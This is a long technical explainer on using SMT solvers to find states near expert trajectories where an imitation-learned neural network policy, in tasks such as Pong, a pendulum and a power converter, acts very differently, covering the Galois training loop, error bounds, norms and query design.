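# Finding states near expert trajectories where a neural network policy acts very differently, using SMT solvers

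## The test and the project it came from

A neural network policy takes in a description of the current situation and outputs an action. Engineers often train such a network to copy an expert, which may be a person, a planning program or a search procedure. The copy can match the expert in every recorded situation and still act quite differently in one that is almost identical. One test for this fault uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The tester rewrites the network as constraints, picks a situation from the expert's recordings, and uses the solver to search for a nearby situation in which the network acts very differently.

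In the video game Pong, a player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. Suppose the ball comes in slightly above the middle of the paddle, and both the expert and the trained network move up. When the ball is shifted by a hundredth of the screen's height, so that it is still above the middle, the network moves down. A comparison with the recordings will miss this if none of them contains the second situation. The solver can find it because it works on the network's formulas and needs no examples.

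The idea comes from Galois, an American company that specialises in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that programs behave as intended. In *Applying Formal Methods to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zhu and Magill used the test as one step in a longer training procedure.

### Policies, trajectories and copied experts

A state is a description of a situation. In Pong, it could be five numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its speed in each direction, and the paddle's height. A policy is a function from states to actions. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) uses the notation a = π_w(s), where s is the state, a is the action and w stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The paper's running example is a pendulum that a motor must hold upright. Its state is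 two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity, and the action is one number, the motor's push.

A trajectory is the sequence of states that a policy passes through as its actions lead from one state to the next. Imitating an expert also requires a record of the expert's actions, so an expert trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from a person or system that does the task well. The states in it are called expert states.

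A network can learn a policy in two common ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives a reward when things go well. Rewards can be rare. A Pong player scores only when a rally ends, and a rally may take hundreds of small paddle movements, most of which have little to do with the outcome. Zhu and Magill start from this difficulty, noting that reinforcement learning typically needs millions of experiments to find a good policy, which may be unacceptable for a system that has to learn while in operation.

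Imitation learning trains a network on expert trajectories. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, training adjusts the weights until the network's action at each expert state matches the expert's. This is ordinary supervised learning, which is also used to train networks to label photographs.

A policy runs in a closed loop with its environment, so each action affects the next state, whereas an image classifier's label does not affect the next photograph. A small error moves the system slightly off the expert's path. The network has fewer training examples there and makes more errors, which move the system further off.

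Suppose the network errs with probability p at each step while it is on the expert's states, and a run lasts T steps. If each error spoiled one step and the network then recovered, the expected number of spoiled steps would be pT. In the worst case the network never recovers, so an error at step t spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summing p(T − t + 1) over every t gives an upper bound of pT(T + 1)/2 on the expected number of spoiled steps, which grows with the square of the run's length. With p = 0.001, the bound is about 5 spoiled steps in a 100-step run and about 500 in a 1,000-step run, compared with 0.1 and 1 for a network that always recovers. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a quadratic bound of this kind in 2010.

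A year later, with Geoffrey Gordon, they published the standard remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The trainer first clones the expert as before, then lets the network drive and records the states it reaches, including the bad ones. The expert supplies the right action for each of those states, and the trainer adds the new pairs to the dataset, retrains on everything and repeats. After some rounds the dataset covers the states that the network tends to visit. If the network errs with probability p on those states, the extra cost grows in proportion to T times the most that a single wrong action can add to it when the expert takes over afterwards.

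DAgger needs an expert on call, which is demanding if the expert is human. Its guarantee also concerns average error, so the copy can still act absurdly in a few states. *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers* gives some reason to take that gap seriously. The paper measures how long copied controllers stay with the original before diverging, in three test environments including Pong. By this measure, existing copying methods with proven accuracy bounds did not do well, and plain behavioural cloning could beat them. The wider problem has persisted since 2017. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey of the field, demonstrations still come without guarantees, and robots that learn from them can become unsafe through overfitting, which means fitting the examples too closely to cope with anything else.

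### What an SMT solver takes in and returns

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". The input is a list of variables and a set of constraints on them, which the user can join with "and", "or" and "not". Here is a small one, in which x and y are real numbers:

x + y = 10

x > 2y

The solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, and values that work, such as x = 8 and y = 2. If we add a third constraint, y > 4, it returns "unsat", because x must then be above 8 and the two cannot add up to 10. An unsat result proves that no pair of real numbers meets all the constraints. Testing pairs one at a time could not prove this, because there are infinitely many.

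The "theories" in the name are the kinds of mathematics that the solver can reason about. The choice of theory can change the result. For example, 2x = 5 is sat if x is a real number and unsat if x must be an integer. A typical solver alternates between two parts, one that chooses which "or" branches to assume and one that checks whether the resulting arithmetic is consistent. If it isn't, the solver records why and avoids every other combination of branches that would fail in the same way.

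In practice, the solver can also time out. The number of combinations can double with each new "or", so on a hard problem the solver may reach its time limit without finding a solution or proving that none exists. A timeout is no evidence either way, so counting it as a pass would be a mistake.

To prove that something *always* holds, the user asks the solver for an exception. *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to*, a 2017 blog post, describes how a Stanford team that included Guy Katz and Clark Barrett built Reluplex, a prototype SMT solver for neural networks, and applied it to a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. They could check, for example, that the network always advises a right turn when another plane is near and approaching from the left. The query requires that a plane is near and approaching from the left and that the advice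 is not a right turn. If the solver returns unsat, the property holds; if it returns sat, it also provides an encounter in which the network gives the wrong advice. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) argue for verifying learned policies as well as testing them because verification produces either a proof or a concrete violation.

The test near expert trajectories is the same kind of solver query over a much smaller region. It takes one expert state, a radius around it, and an action gap, which is the smallest difference between two actions that counts as large. A state inside the radius where the policy's action differs by at least the action gap is an edge case. The Galois project is distinctive because Zhu and Magill wanted sat results, which gave them edge cases they could train on. In the aviation example, a sat result reveals a problem in a finished network.

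### The training loop at Galois

Zhu and Magill had no human expert, so they generated expert trajectories automatically with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The ordinary version builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. In each round it moves down the tree, favoring actions that have done well so far but sometimes choosing ones it has hardly tried. It then adds a new state at the bottom, simulates what follows (often with random moves), and uses the outcome to update the scores of the actions along the way. After many rounds, the scores at the top of the tree are a decent guide to which action is best.

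This takes a lot of computation. With three actions per step, a full tree twenty steps deep has about 3.5 billion paths. Tree search visits only a fraction of them, but it still uses computation on states that the policy already handles well. Zhu and Magill call ordinary methods "eager" for this reason and call their own lazy, because it searches only where something has gone wrong.

The loop starts by running the current policy in a simulator, which checks each run against a set of safety properties. For Pong, the obvious property is that the paddle never misses the ball, although the report's abstract does not state it. A run that breaks a property is a counterexample, which guides the search.

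The search then goes back over the failed trajectory and forces the policy to take other actions at key states, until it has a version of the run that satisfies the properties. Say the paddle moves one unit per step. Ten steps before the miss it was level with the point where the ball would arrive, and then the network moved it down six times in a row. With four steps left the paddle is six units away and nothing can save the rally. With five steps left it was five units away, and an unbroken run of upward moves would just have got there. So the search has to go back at least that far before a different action does any good. (The numbers are invented for illustration. The abstract gives no rule for picking the key states.)

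The repaired trajectory is added to the dataset as an expert trajectory, and supervised learning updates the policy on everything collected so far. As in DAgger, the dataset grows over the iterations to cover the inputs that the policy is likely to encounter. Unlike in DAgger, a search procedure with a simulator makes the corrections, so they can be made at any time and for any state.

Because the search produces expert trajectories only when the policy fails, there may be few of them, and a policy trained on a small dataset can be wrong in many states that its own runs have not yet reached. To look for such errors, Zhu and Magill encode the network as constraints and use an SMT solver to compute states that are near those on an expert trajectory but where the policy chooses a significantly different action. They expect a robust policy to act similarly at neighbouring states, so they consider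 the exceptions likely to matter for safety.

The abstract could mean that the policy's action at a nearby state differs from the expert's action at the expert state, or from the policy's own action at the expert state. These comparisons are equivalent where the network has copied the expert correctly. Elsewhere they can give different results, so anyone writing the query has to choose one.

The solver proposes edge cases, so training can use them before the policy reaches them by chance. It does not supply the correct action for these cases, so Zhu and Magill run the tree search again to test the policy on them and improve it. *Introspection Learning*, a 2019 paper, also builds SMT queries to a policy into reinforcement learning.

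### What the project reported

Zhu and Magill state that their algorithm "enabled policy training with several orders of magnitude less data", and they support this with a case study on Pong. This is a large claim, since even two orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred. Galois repeated it in softer terms in its *2017 Highlights*, as "dramatically less data", and credited the techniques "in combination".

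The loop has at least three features that could reduce the data needed: it learns from an expert instead of from rare rewards, searches only around failures, and adds edge cases found by the solver. The abstract gives no separate figure for the edge cases. Learning from an expert might account for most of the reduction by itself, since a policy that receives the right action at every step has far more to learn from than one that receives a score at the end of a rally. It is also unclear what counts as data. Tree search runs the simulator many times to produce one good trajectory, so counting only the finished trajectories would make the method look more data-efficient than it is.

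The abstract also leaves out what a reader would need to repeat the test. It does not give the size of the network, the radius, the action gap or the number of edge cases that the solver found, and it does not name the method that needed so much more data. Pong is a small problem as well, at least when the state is a handful of numbers and not an image of the screen. The report is best read as the source of an idea that worked as part of a system on one game. It is weak evidence about how much the SMT step contributes. (Anyone who wants to cite it should copy the title from the top of its web page. The ready-made citation underneath has the right authors but the title of an unrelated Galois report on hardware security.)

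Magill presented the work at an Air Force Research Laboratory symposium in 2017 and gave a talk with the same title, *Using Formal Methods to Reason About Neural Network Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), at a conference on high-confidence software the following May. Barrett, from the Reluplex team, was next on the programme with a talk on formally verified neural networks.

By 2019 Zhu and Magill, working with two colleagues at Purdue University, had stopped trying to repair the network. They reported that the best neural network verifiers of the time were ineffective for a controller that has to stay safe over unlimited time in a complex environment. So they treated the network as a black box, wrote a much simpler program that roughly imitates it, and proved that program safe. For the pendulum, the program is a single line that adds −12.05 times the angle to −5.87 times the angular velocity.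 The program acts as a shield, overriding the network whenever one of the network's actions would take the system out of the region that the proof covers.

The test used a pendulum with tighter safety limits than the network had been trained for, in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. The pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times without the shield and never with it. The shield overrode only 414 of the five million decisions.

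## Why a sharp change of action near an expert state is a warning

The search rests on Zhu and Magill's expectation, in *Applying Formal Methods to Reinforcement Learning*, that a robust policy acts similarly at neighbouring states. The full argument from an edge case to a safety problem has four premises:

1. The expert's action is safe at the expert state.
2. Nearby states usually call for similar actions.
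3. The system can reach the nearby state, or a sensor error can make it look as if it has.
4. The policy's different action leads to harm.

The solver checks none of these. A sat result establishes only that an edge case exists. The query contains the network's formulas but nothing about how the environment behaves or what counts as a failure, so the tester has to check those separately. A successful recording is fair evidence that the expert's action was safe, although experts also make mistakes and recover from them. Whether the system can reach the nearby state depends on the environment and the sensors. In Pong, for instance, the five numbers that make up a state can easily describe a ball speed that the game never produces. Testers usually need a simulator to establish harm, and a later section covers those checks.

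Some evidence suggests that nearby states call for similar actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, studied agents whose observations an attacker slightly alters. They observed that the true state and the altered one typically share the same best action, and they argue that the exceptions take up almost none of the state space in complex tasks. If so, a nearby state picked at random will probably call for the same action. But a solver searches for states where the network's action changes, and if the network has copied the expert well, those include the rare places where the best action changes too. Exceptions will therefore be more common among the edge cases a solver finds than among states in general.

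### How wrong the policy must be

A short calculation makes the argument precise. Let s be the expert state and s′ the state that the solver finds, at most ε away. Write π for the policy, π_E for the expert, and |a − b| for the distance between two actions. The calculation needs three facts:

|π(s′) − π(s)| ≥ δ

|π(s) − π_E(s)| ≤ η

|π_E(s′) − π_E(s)| ≤ Lε

The solver provides the top line, where δ is the action gap. In the middle line, η is the policy's error at the expert state, which the tester can measure from the recording. The bottom line assumes that, in this task, the expert's action changes by at most L per unit of distance.

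One can go from π(s) to π(s′) directly, or by way of π_E(s) and then π_E(s′). The detour is at least as long as the direct route, so

δ ≤ η + Lε + |π(s′) − π_E(s′)|

and therefore

|π(s′) − π_E(s′)| ≥ δ − η − Lε.

If actions range from −1 to 1, with δ = 0.5, η = 0.05, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the network's action changes by at least 0.5 between the expert state and the found state. Up to 0.05 of that change could correct the network's own error at the expert state, and up to 0.1 could be a change that the expert would make too. The policy's action at the found state is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.35 away from what the expert would do there.

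The bound depends heavily on L. With the other numbers unchanged, it falls to zero at L = 4.5, and real controllers can be steeper than that. If the expert were the one-line pendulum program described earlier, L would be about 13.4 (the square root of 12.05² + 5.87², from the program's two coefficients), and the expert's action could change by 1.34 within a radius of 0.1. A search with an action gap of 0.5 would then return edge cases even for a perfect copy of a safe controller.

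If the system is really at s and a faulty sensor reports s′, the right action is still π_E(s). The expert's behaviour at s′ no longer matters, so the bound does not include L, and the policy's error is at least δ − η, or 0.45 in the example. This bound holds however abruptly the expert's action changes. Under the other reading of the Galois abstract, testers compare the policy's action at s′ with the expert's recorded action at s. The bound then does not include η, and the error at s′ is at least δ − Lε, or 0.4.

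### Forks, switches and policies that never change

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards an obstacle, with its target directly behind the obstacle. The vehicle should steer left if it is slightly left of the centre line and right if it is slightly right of it. The correct action jumps over an arbitrarily small distance, so no finite L covers the jump and the bound is useless. Here the solver may return a state in which the policy does exactly what the expert would do.

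In a closed, bounded space with obstacles, no smooth control law can bring a system to its target from every starting point and keep it there, a known result that motivates *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026). An expert that always reaches its target in such a space must therefore change its action abruptly somewhere, and more training cannot remove that jump.

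Forks still deserve inspection because a small sensor error near one can cause a crash. In *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022), de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw trained a policy to steer a simulated vehicle around an obstacle. The vehicle moved forward at a constant speed and had five steering options, and the policy learned to pass the obstacle on whichever side the vehicle was already on. They then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the reading of the vehicle's sideways position, in a space three units wide. The vehicle still got past when it started 0.15 to either side of the centre line, but it crashed when it started on the line. Each time it drifted left, the noisy reading could place it on the right, so it would steer right, and the same happened in the other direction. The corrections cancelled out and the vehicle drove straight into the obstacle, although each action suited the reported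 position.

They fixed this by training two policies, one for each side, on regions that overlap around the centre line. The vehicle keeps its current policy until it leaves that policy's region. Because the overlap is wider than the sensor noise, the noise can no longer make the vehicle switch back and forth. With the same noise, the vehicle cleared the obstacle. An edge case at a fork may therefore call for a design change even when no action is wrong.

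Policies with a short list of actions raise the same difficulty in a milder form. A Pong policy that can only move the paddle up, move it down or keep it still has to switch actions somewhere, unless it does the same thing in every state. If the tester counts up versus down as a large difference, any boundary between them that passes within the radius of an expert state produces an edge case, however good the policy is. Some of these edge cases will be harmless. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024), from a later Galois project, uses Pong to illustrate that a wrong move may do no harm while the ball is far away, because the paddle has time to correct it, but can lose the point when the ball is very close.

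A bad policy can also pass the test. A policy that never moves the paddle takes the same action in every state, so the solver returns unsat for every expert state, every radius and every positive action gap. Yet its error η is large at the states where the expert moves. An unsat result is therefore weak evidence of a good policy unless the tester has also checked that the policy copies the expert accurately.

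Even an accurate copy with no sharp changes can fail. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, considered systems in which the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast, with experts whose actions vary smoothly. They proved that on some such tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from recordings will make far larger errors when it runs than it makes on the expert's data. The ratio grows exponentially with the length of the run. (The quadratic bound for cloned policies doesn't contradict this. It assumes that the network is exactly right on most steps, whereas a network with continuous actions is nearly always slightly off.)

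The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings contain too little information to identify the system. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would be a poor copy of the expert. A learner that copies closely will destabilise one of the systems, and small errors will then grow at each step. An error that grows by 10% per step, for example, is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. In a simulation of one such system, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy. Plain behavioural cloning does work if the recordings cover a wide enough spread of states.

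### When a wrong action matters

An error of 0.35 in an action can be fatal or irrelevant. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, derive an upper limit on the damage when a policy's observations may be off by up to ε. The expected total reward falls by at most α times the largest change in action that the wrong observation causes. For a policy without randomness,

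α = (L_r + γ R_max L_P / (1 − γ)) / (1 − γ).

L_r and L_P bound how fast the reward and the environment's response change with the state and action, R_max is the largest reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and the other three set to 1, α is 10,000. The total reward then cannot exceed 100, so the limit is informative only for action changes below 0.01.

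Under the guarantee, the loss must be small if the policy's action barely changes, but a large change doesn't imply a large loss. In an edge case with δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the policy's action changes by at least 5 per unit of distance between the two states. Wu and colleagues note that a policy with a high rate of change is not necessarily fragile.

Experiments suggest that the damage is concentrated in a few moments. Grushin and colleagues define the criticality of a moment as the expected loss of reward if random actions replace the agent's own for a set number of steps. Measuring this takes many simulated runs, so they also used a quick substitute, the gap between the network's scores for its best and worst actions. In the shooting game Beamrider, this gap was in its top 5% of values just before 47% of deaths for one agent and 22% for another that they had trained by a different method.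 The gap can also be wrong because it depends on the network's own scores. In Pong, one network's scores appeared to understate how critical some situations were.

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, studied the worst case instead of the average in robot arms trained on demonstrations. They froze the trained policy and trained an adversary, a second network that makes a small change to each action, to cause failure. They trained a critic alongside it to estimate how a run will end if the robot takes a given action in a given state. The criticality score of an expert state is how much the critic's estimate worsens when the adversary alters the expert's action there.

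As a check on the scores, the adversary acted on only a fraction of the steps, either the highest-scoring ones or the same fraction chosen at random. Each coordinate of an action ranged from −1 to 1.

| Simulated task | Largest change per coordinate | Share of steps | Drop in success, high-score steps | Drop in success, random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 0.005 | 5% | 13 points | 6 points |
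| Turning a faucet | 0.005 | 5% | 13 points | 4 points |
| Inserting a peg | 0.002 | 30% | 13 points | 6 points |
| Hammering a nail | 0.20 | 10% | 20 points | 1 point |

Each figure comes from 100 runs per condition, so chance could easily produce a difference of six or seven points. Only the hammering result is clear by itself, though all four differences are in the same direction. Random changes of the same size at the high-score steps hardly affected success, so the direction of an error matters as well as its timing.

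The critical moments were not always obvious. In the hammering task, the criticality score peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle but not yet touching it. Distance to the object was a poor guide. When Ciftci and colleagues retrained the policies with extra weight on states near the object, average success across the four tasks fell from 48.5% to 2%. Putting extra weight on states with high criticality scores instead raised it to 61.5%, although peg insertion did not improve. On a real robot arm, weighting by criticality raised success from 56% to 76% in one task and from 56% to 88% in another, with 25 runs for each figure.

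These results show that the size of an action change is only loosely related to the harm it does. An action gap of 0.5 is a hundred times the largest change the adversary could make to a coordinate in the cube-stacking task. A search for gaps that large could miss errors that ruin a grasp and still return harmless changes that occur while the arm is moving through free space. The comparison is rough because the adversary acted on many steps of a run, while an edge case concerns a single state.

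A high average score doesn't establish that a policy is safe either. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) tested controllers on the pendulum and on a cart that must swing a pole upright in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far, to look for the starting states that led to the worst runs. They wanted to find persistent solutions, which are runs that stay at least a set distance from the target throughout, and they confirmed many of these with computer-assisted proofs to rule out rounding errors as the cause.

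On the pendulum, where a perfect score is 0, a deep network averaged −149 over runs of 200 steps. The worst run that the search found scored −426 over 1,000 steps. The lengths differ, but a pendulum that has reached the upright position loses almost nothing per step, so the extra steps alone don't explain the gap. The cart was worse. With the simulator's time step halved, the deep network averaged 761 with a standard deviation of only 18, yet the search found a start that led to an accumulated penalty of about 396,000. (That penalty also counts speed, and the search let runs continue after the cart had left its track, so the two numbers are not on the same scale.)

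Simple formulas that imitated the network had more of these bad runs. For the pendulum, two such formulas averaged −165 and −207, but the search found a run of 1,000 steps that scored −9,870. That is π² per step, the penalty for hanging straight down the whole time. Both formulas give a push of exactly zero when the pendulum hangs motionless, so it never starts to swing. The action does not jump anywhere near that state, so a search for sharp changes would not find this fault.

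## Choosing the states, the distance and the action gap

For an expert state s_i, a radius ε and an action gap δ, the basic query is to find a state s such that

‖s − s_i‖ ≤ ε and ‖π(s) − π(s_i)‖ ≥ δ.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns the difference between two lists of numbers into a single distance. The tester runs the network at s_i beforehand, so π(s_i) is a plain number (or list of numbers) and only s is unknown. Suppose the pendulum network outputs 0.2 at an expert state with angle 0.05 and angular velocity −0.1. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.5, and with each feature free to move by up to ε, the query becomes

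0.03 ≤ angle ≤ 0.07

−0.12 ≤ angular velocity ≤ −0.08

π(angle, angular velocity) ≥ 0.7 or ≤ −0.3.

*Applying Formal Methods to Reinforcement Learning* refers to "nearby" states and "significantly different" actions. This wording fits many versions of the query, and those versions can give opposite results for the same network.

### Which expert states to test

Consecutive states in a recording are usually close together, so their search regions overlap and testing all of them wastes time. Suppose the tester keeps enough states that every recorded state is within a distance ρ < ε of a tested one. Any state within ε − ρ of a skipped state is then within ε of a tested one, so the search covers it.

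The query now compares actions with the action at the tested state, which may differ from the action at the skipped state. The tester can allow for this by halving the gap. If the query is unsat for a gap of δ/2, the actions at the skipped state and its neighbour are both within δ/2 of the action at the tested state, so they differ from each other by less than δ. For example, with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, the search still covers a radius of 0.08 around every skipped state.

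If there isn't time for all of these, the tester can start where a wrong action would do the most harm, using criticality scores like those described earlier. The tester should also expect edge cases next to states where the task requires precision. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) studies a simulated taxi that collects a passenger at one landmark and delivers them to another. For a given state, its program finds the connected set of surrounding states in which the policy takes the same action. When the taxi was next to the passenger and the trained policy chose to pick them up, this set contained just three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should.

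In a state where the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger, the trained policy's set contained 125 states. A half-trained policy drove north instead, and its set contained only the starting state. An edge case next to a driving state is therefore more suspicious than one next to a pickup state.

### Measuring the distance between states

The most convenient norm is the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single feature. The search region is then a box, as in the pendulum query, and each feature needs only two linear inequalities. A box suits sensors with independent errors, each up to a known amount. The 1-norm sums the absolute changes, so a state can move a long way in one feature or a little in several. The Euclidean norm is straight-line distance. It involves squares, which a solver restricted to linear arithmetic cannot handle.

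The difference between norms grows with the number of features. In Euclidean distance, a corner of the box is ε√n from the centre, where n is the number of features. This distance is 2.2ε for Pong's five features and 5.5ε for a state with thirty features. Any limit on how fast an action changes must use the same norm as the query. The one-line pendulum program's action changes by at most 13.4 per unit of Euclidean distance, but by up to 17.9 (12.05 + 5.87) per unit in the maximum norm, because both features can change by the full amount at once.

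A single radius also makes little sense if one feature is in metres and another in metres per second. The tester can give each feature j its own scale w_j and let it move by at most εw_j. Good candidates for the scale are the sensor's error, the feature's spread in the expert recordings and its full range. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) examines a controller whose inputs are all scaled to run from 0 to 1 using their expected limits, so a radius of 0.01 means 1% of each range. This is simple but can mislead, because if a feature spends nearly all its time in a tenth of its range, 1% of the range is 10% of its usual variation.

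Setting a feature's scale to zero keeps it fixed. This suits inputs that the policy always receives accurately, such as the number of segments left in a streamed video. Categorical features need a separate rule because the difference between two categories has no numerical meaning. Elashkin and Grumberg add 1 to the distance for each categorical feature that differs, so changing the passenger's destination counts as much as moving the taxi by one square. With a radius below 1, this rule keeps every categorical feature fixed.

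The tester can also limit the direction of a change. Zangooei and colleagues let a measured network speed rise while the other inputs stay fixed, and search for cases where the policy then picks a lower video quality. Such a case is stronger evidence of a fault than a sharp change alone, because the tester specified in advance which direction is wrong.

Even a well-scaled box can contain states that never occur. Extra constraints can remove them, for example by keeping the paddle inside the court and limiting the ball to speeds the game produces. Policies that take a series of past measurements as input may need constraints on the whole series. A controller might reasonably ignore one low bandwidth reading after a steady rise, and Zangooei and colleagues show how to exclude such histories from the search.

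If the constraints are too loose, the solver may return impossible states, but the tester can discard them and tighten the query. An unsat result still holds, because the query covered all the real states as well as some impossible ones. Constraints that are too tight are worse, because they can exclude a real edge case and the tester can't tell from the result that this has happened.

### Policies that choose from a list

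When a policy chooses from a list of actions, the network usually gives each action a score and the policy takes the highest. The action gap then becomes a change in the top-scoring action. Suppose the policy chooses action k at s_i. For each other action j, the tester searches for a state within the radius where j's score is at least as high as all the rest. (The phrase "at least as high" allows ties, so the tester may want to require a small lead.)

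Some changes in action matter more than others. In Pong, the tester can number the actions 1 for up, 0 for still and −1 for down, and set δ = 2 so that only a switch between up and down counts. This removes many of the harmless hits that occur at the boundary between two actions. If the actions have no natural order, the tester can make a table of how different each pair is and run queries only for the pairs whose difference is at least δ.

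### What to compare the action with

The basic query compares the policy's action at s with its action at s_i. The tester can instead compare the policy's action at s with the expert's recorded action a_i, with the action of a second policy π′, or with the action of the expert itself, if the expert is a controller π_E that the tester can write as constraints.

The last column of the table gives the gap for one made-up case. At s_i the policy's action is 0.3 and the expert's is 0.6. At s the policy's action is 0, the second policy's is 0.4 and the expert's is 0.1.

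| Compared with | Condition | What a hit means | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own action at s_i | ‖π(s) − π(s_i)‖ ≥ δ | The policy's action changes sharply near s_i | 0.3 |
| The expert's recorded action | ‖π(s) − a_i‖ ≥ δ | The policy's action at s is far from what the expert did at s_i | 0.6 |
| A second policy | ‖π(s) − π′(s)‖ ≥ δ | The policies disagree at s, so at least one is δ/2 or more from the right action | 0.4 |
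| The expert controller | ‖π(s) − π_E(s)‖ ≥ δ | The policy's action is far from the expert's at s itself | 0.1 |

With δ = 0.5, only the comparison with the recorded action gives a hit. It is a false alarm, because the expert's own action falls from 0.6 to 0.1 between the two states and the policy is almost right at s.

Unlike the basic query, the comparison with the recorded action can expose a policy that never changes its action. It can also return s_i itself if the policy copied the expert badly there. The tester should check for that first by running the network once on s_i, which doesn't require a solver.

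Comparing with an expert controller gives the clearest result, because it needs no assumption about how quickly the expert's action changes. It can also find a switch that the policy failed to learn. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) warns that the closed loop can become unstable if the expert switches between pieces of its control law and the learned policy does not reproduce the switch. A policy that changes smoothly where the expert switches has no sharp change of its own, so the basic query would miss the fault. However, few experts can be encoded in a query. A human can't be, and a tree search with a simulator would be far too complicated in practice.

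A tester who knows which actions are wrong does not need a comparison. *Introspection Learning* used a simulated moon lander and searched for states where the lander was to the left or right of the landing zone and the network chose to move further away. Serrano and Warren divided this part of the state space into boxes and skipped those that could not contain such a state.

### The largest gap and the smallest radius

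A single query gives a yes or no for one choice of ε and δ. The tester can get more information by fixing one of them and optimising the other:

G(ε) = the largest ‖π(s) − π(s_i)‖ among states with ‖s − s_i‖ ≤ ε

R(δ) = the smallest ‖s − s_i‖ among states with ‖π(s) − π(s_i)‖ ≥ δ

An edge case exists exactly when G(ε) ≥ δ, or equivalently when R(δ) ≤ ε. The tester can use R(δ) to rank expert states by their distance to the nearest edge case before choosing a radius.

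A tester can find either number by bisection with an SMT solver. To find R(δ) when it lies between 0 and 1, the tester first tries a radius of 0.5. A sat result means R(δ) is at most 0.5, and an unsat result means it is larger. Each sat or unsat result at least halves the interval, so seven of them narrow it to less than 0.01. A sat result can narrow it further, because the state the solver returns may be closer than the radius tried. A timeout leaves the interval unchanged.

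A query is unnecessary if the policy's local Lipschitz constant K is below δ/ε. K is the fastest rate at which the policy's action changes between any two states in the search region. Within the radius ε, the action can differ from π(s_i) by at most Kε, so if K is below δ/ε, the difference is less than δ and there can be no edge case. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 5. A K above the threshold doesn't prove that an edge case exists, because the action may change quickly over only a short distance. For example, an action that changes at a rate of 100 over a distance of 0.001 changes by only 0.1.

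Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) point out in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* that K can be calculated by mixed-integer programming for networks built from ReLUs, which are units that compute max(0, x). Mixed-integer programming is optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Zangooei and colleagues caution that a Lipschitz bound on the scores does not directly show whether a policy that chooses from a list of actions is stable, since a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. We also need to know how far the winning score is ahead. If the highest score at s_i leads the next-highest by m, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most K per unit of distance, then the action cannot change at any distance below m/K.

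The radius should be based on the size of a real effect, such as sensor error or the policy's drift from the recordings in trial runs. The action gap δ should be larger than Lε + η, the change in action that the expert's own behaviour and the policy's copying error could explain, as calculated earlier. The best basis for δ is a known tolerance of the system under control.

### A network and the controller it copied

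Schwan and colleagues had such a tolerance for a power converter, a circuit that changes the voltage of a direct current. The expert was a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, applies the first action and plans again. This is a lot of computation for a cheap chip that must act 10,000 times a second, so they trained neural networks to imitate the controller. The state was the current and the voltage, and the action was a single number between 0 and 1.

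One study encoded both the network and the controller and used mixed-integer programming to find the largest difference between their actions. It searched the controller's whole operating region rather than only the states within a set radius of expert states.

For a network trained on 5,000 samples from a standard controller, the largest difference was 0.24, almost a quarter of the action's range. It occurred at zero current and a voltage of 6.79, near a corner of the permitted region, which had a voltage limit of 7. With δ = 0.2, this state would have been a hit under the strictest of the four comparisons, even though a separate calculation proved that the network kept the converter stable around its target.

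They then built a controller that could withstand disturbances of up to 0.1 in its action, and trained a second network on 5,000 samples from it. This time the largest difference was 0.073. This was below the 0.1 limit, so the controller's stability guarantee also held for the network. Close to the target, a simple linear rule takes over from the network. A query with δ = 0.1 over the whole region would be unsat, which would prove that the system is safe to run within its limits, provided that the model of the converter is accurate.

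Lipschitz constants were much less helpful. In another test system, an older method could prove full stability only if the difference between the network and the controller had a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436. The actual constants were generally orders of magnitude larger, but Schwan and colleagues proved stability for most of the networks by checking it directly.

### Networks trained on the same task

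A second policy is easier to obtain than an expert controller, because the tester can train the same network again from a different random start. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) used disagreement between such networks to predict which ones would perform well in new conditions. They hypothesized that good policies resemble one another more than bad ones do, because bad ones go wrong in different ways.

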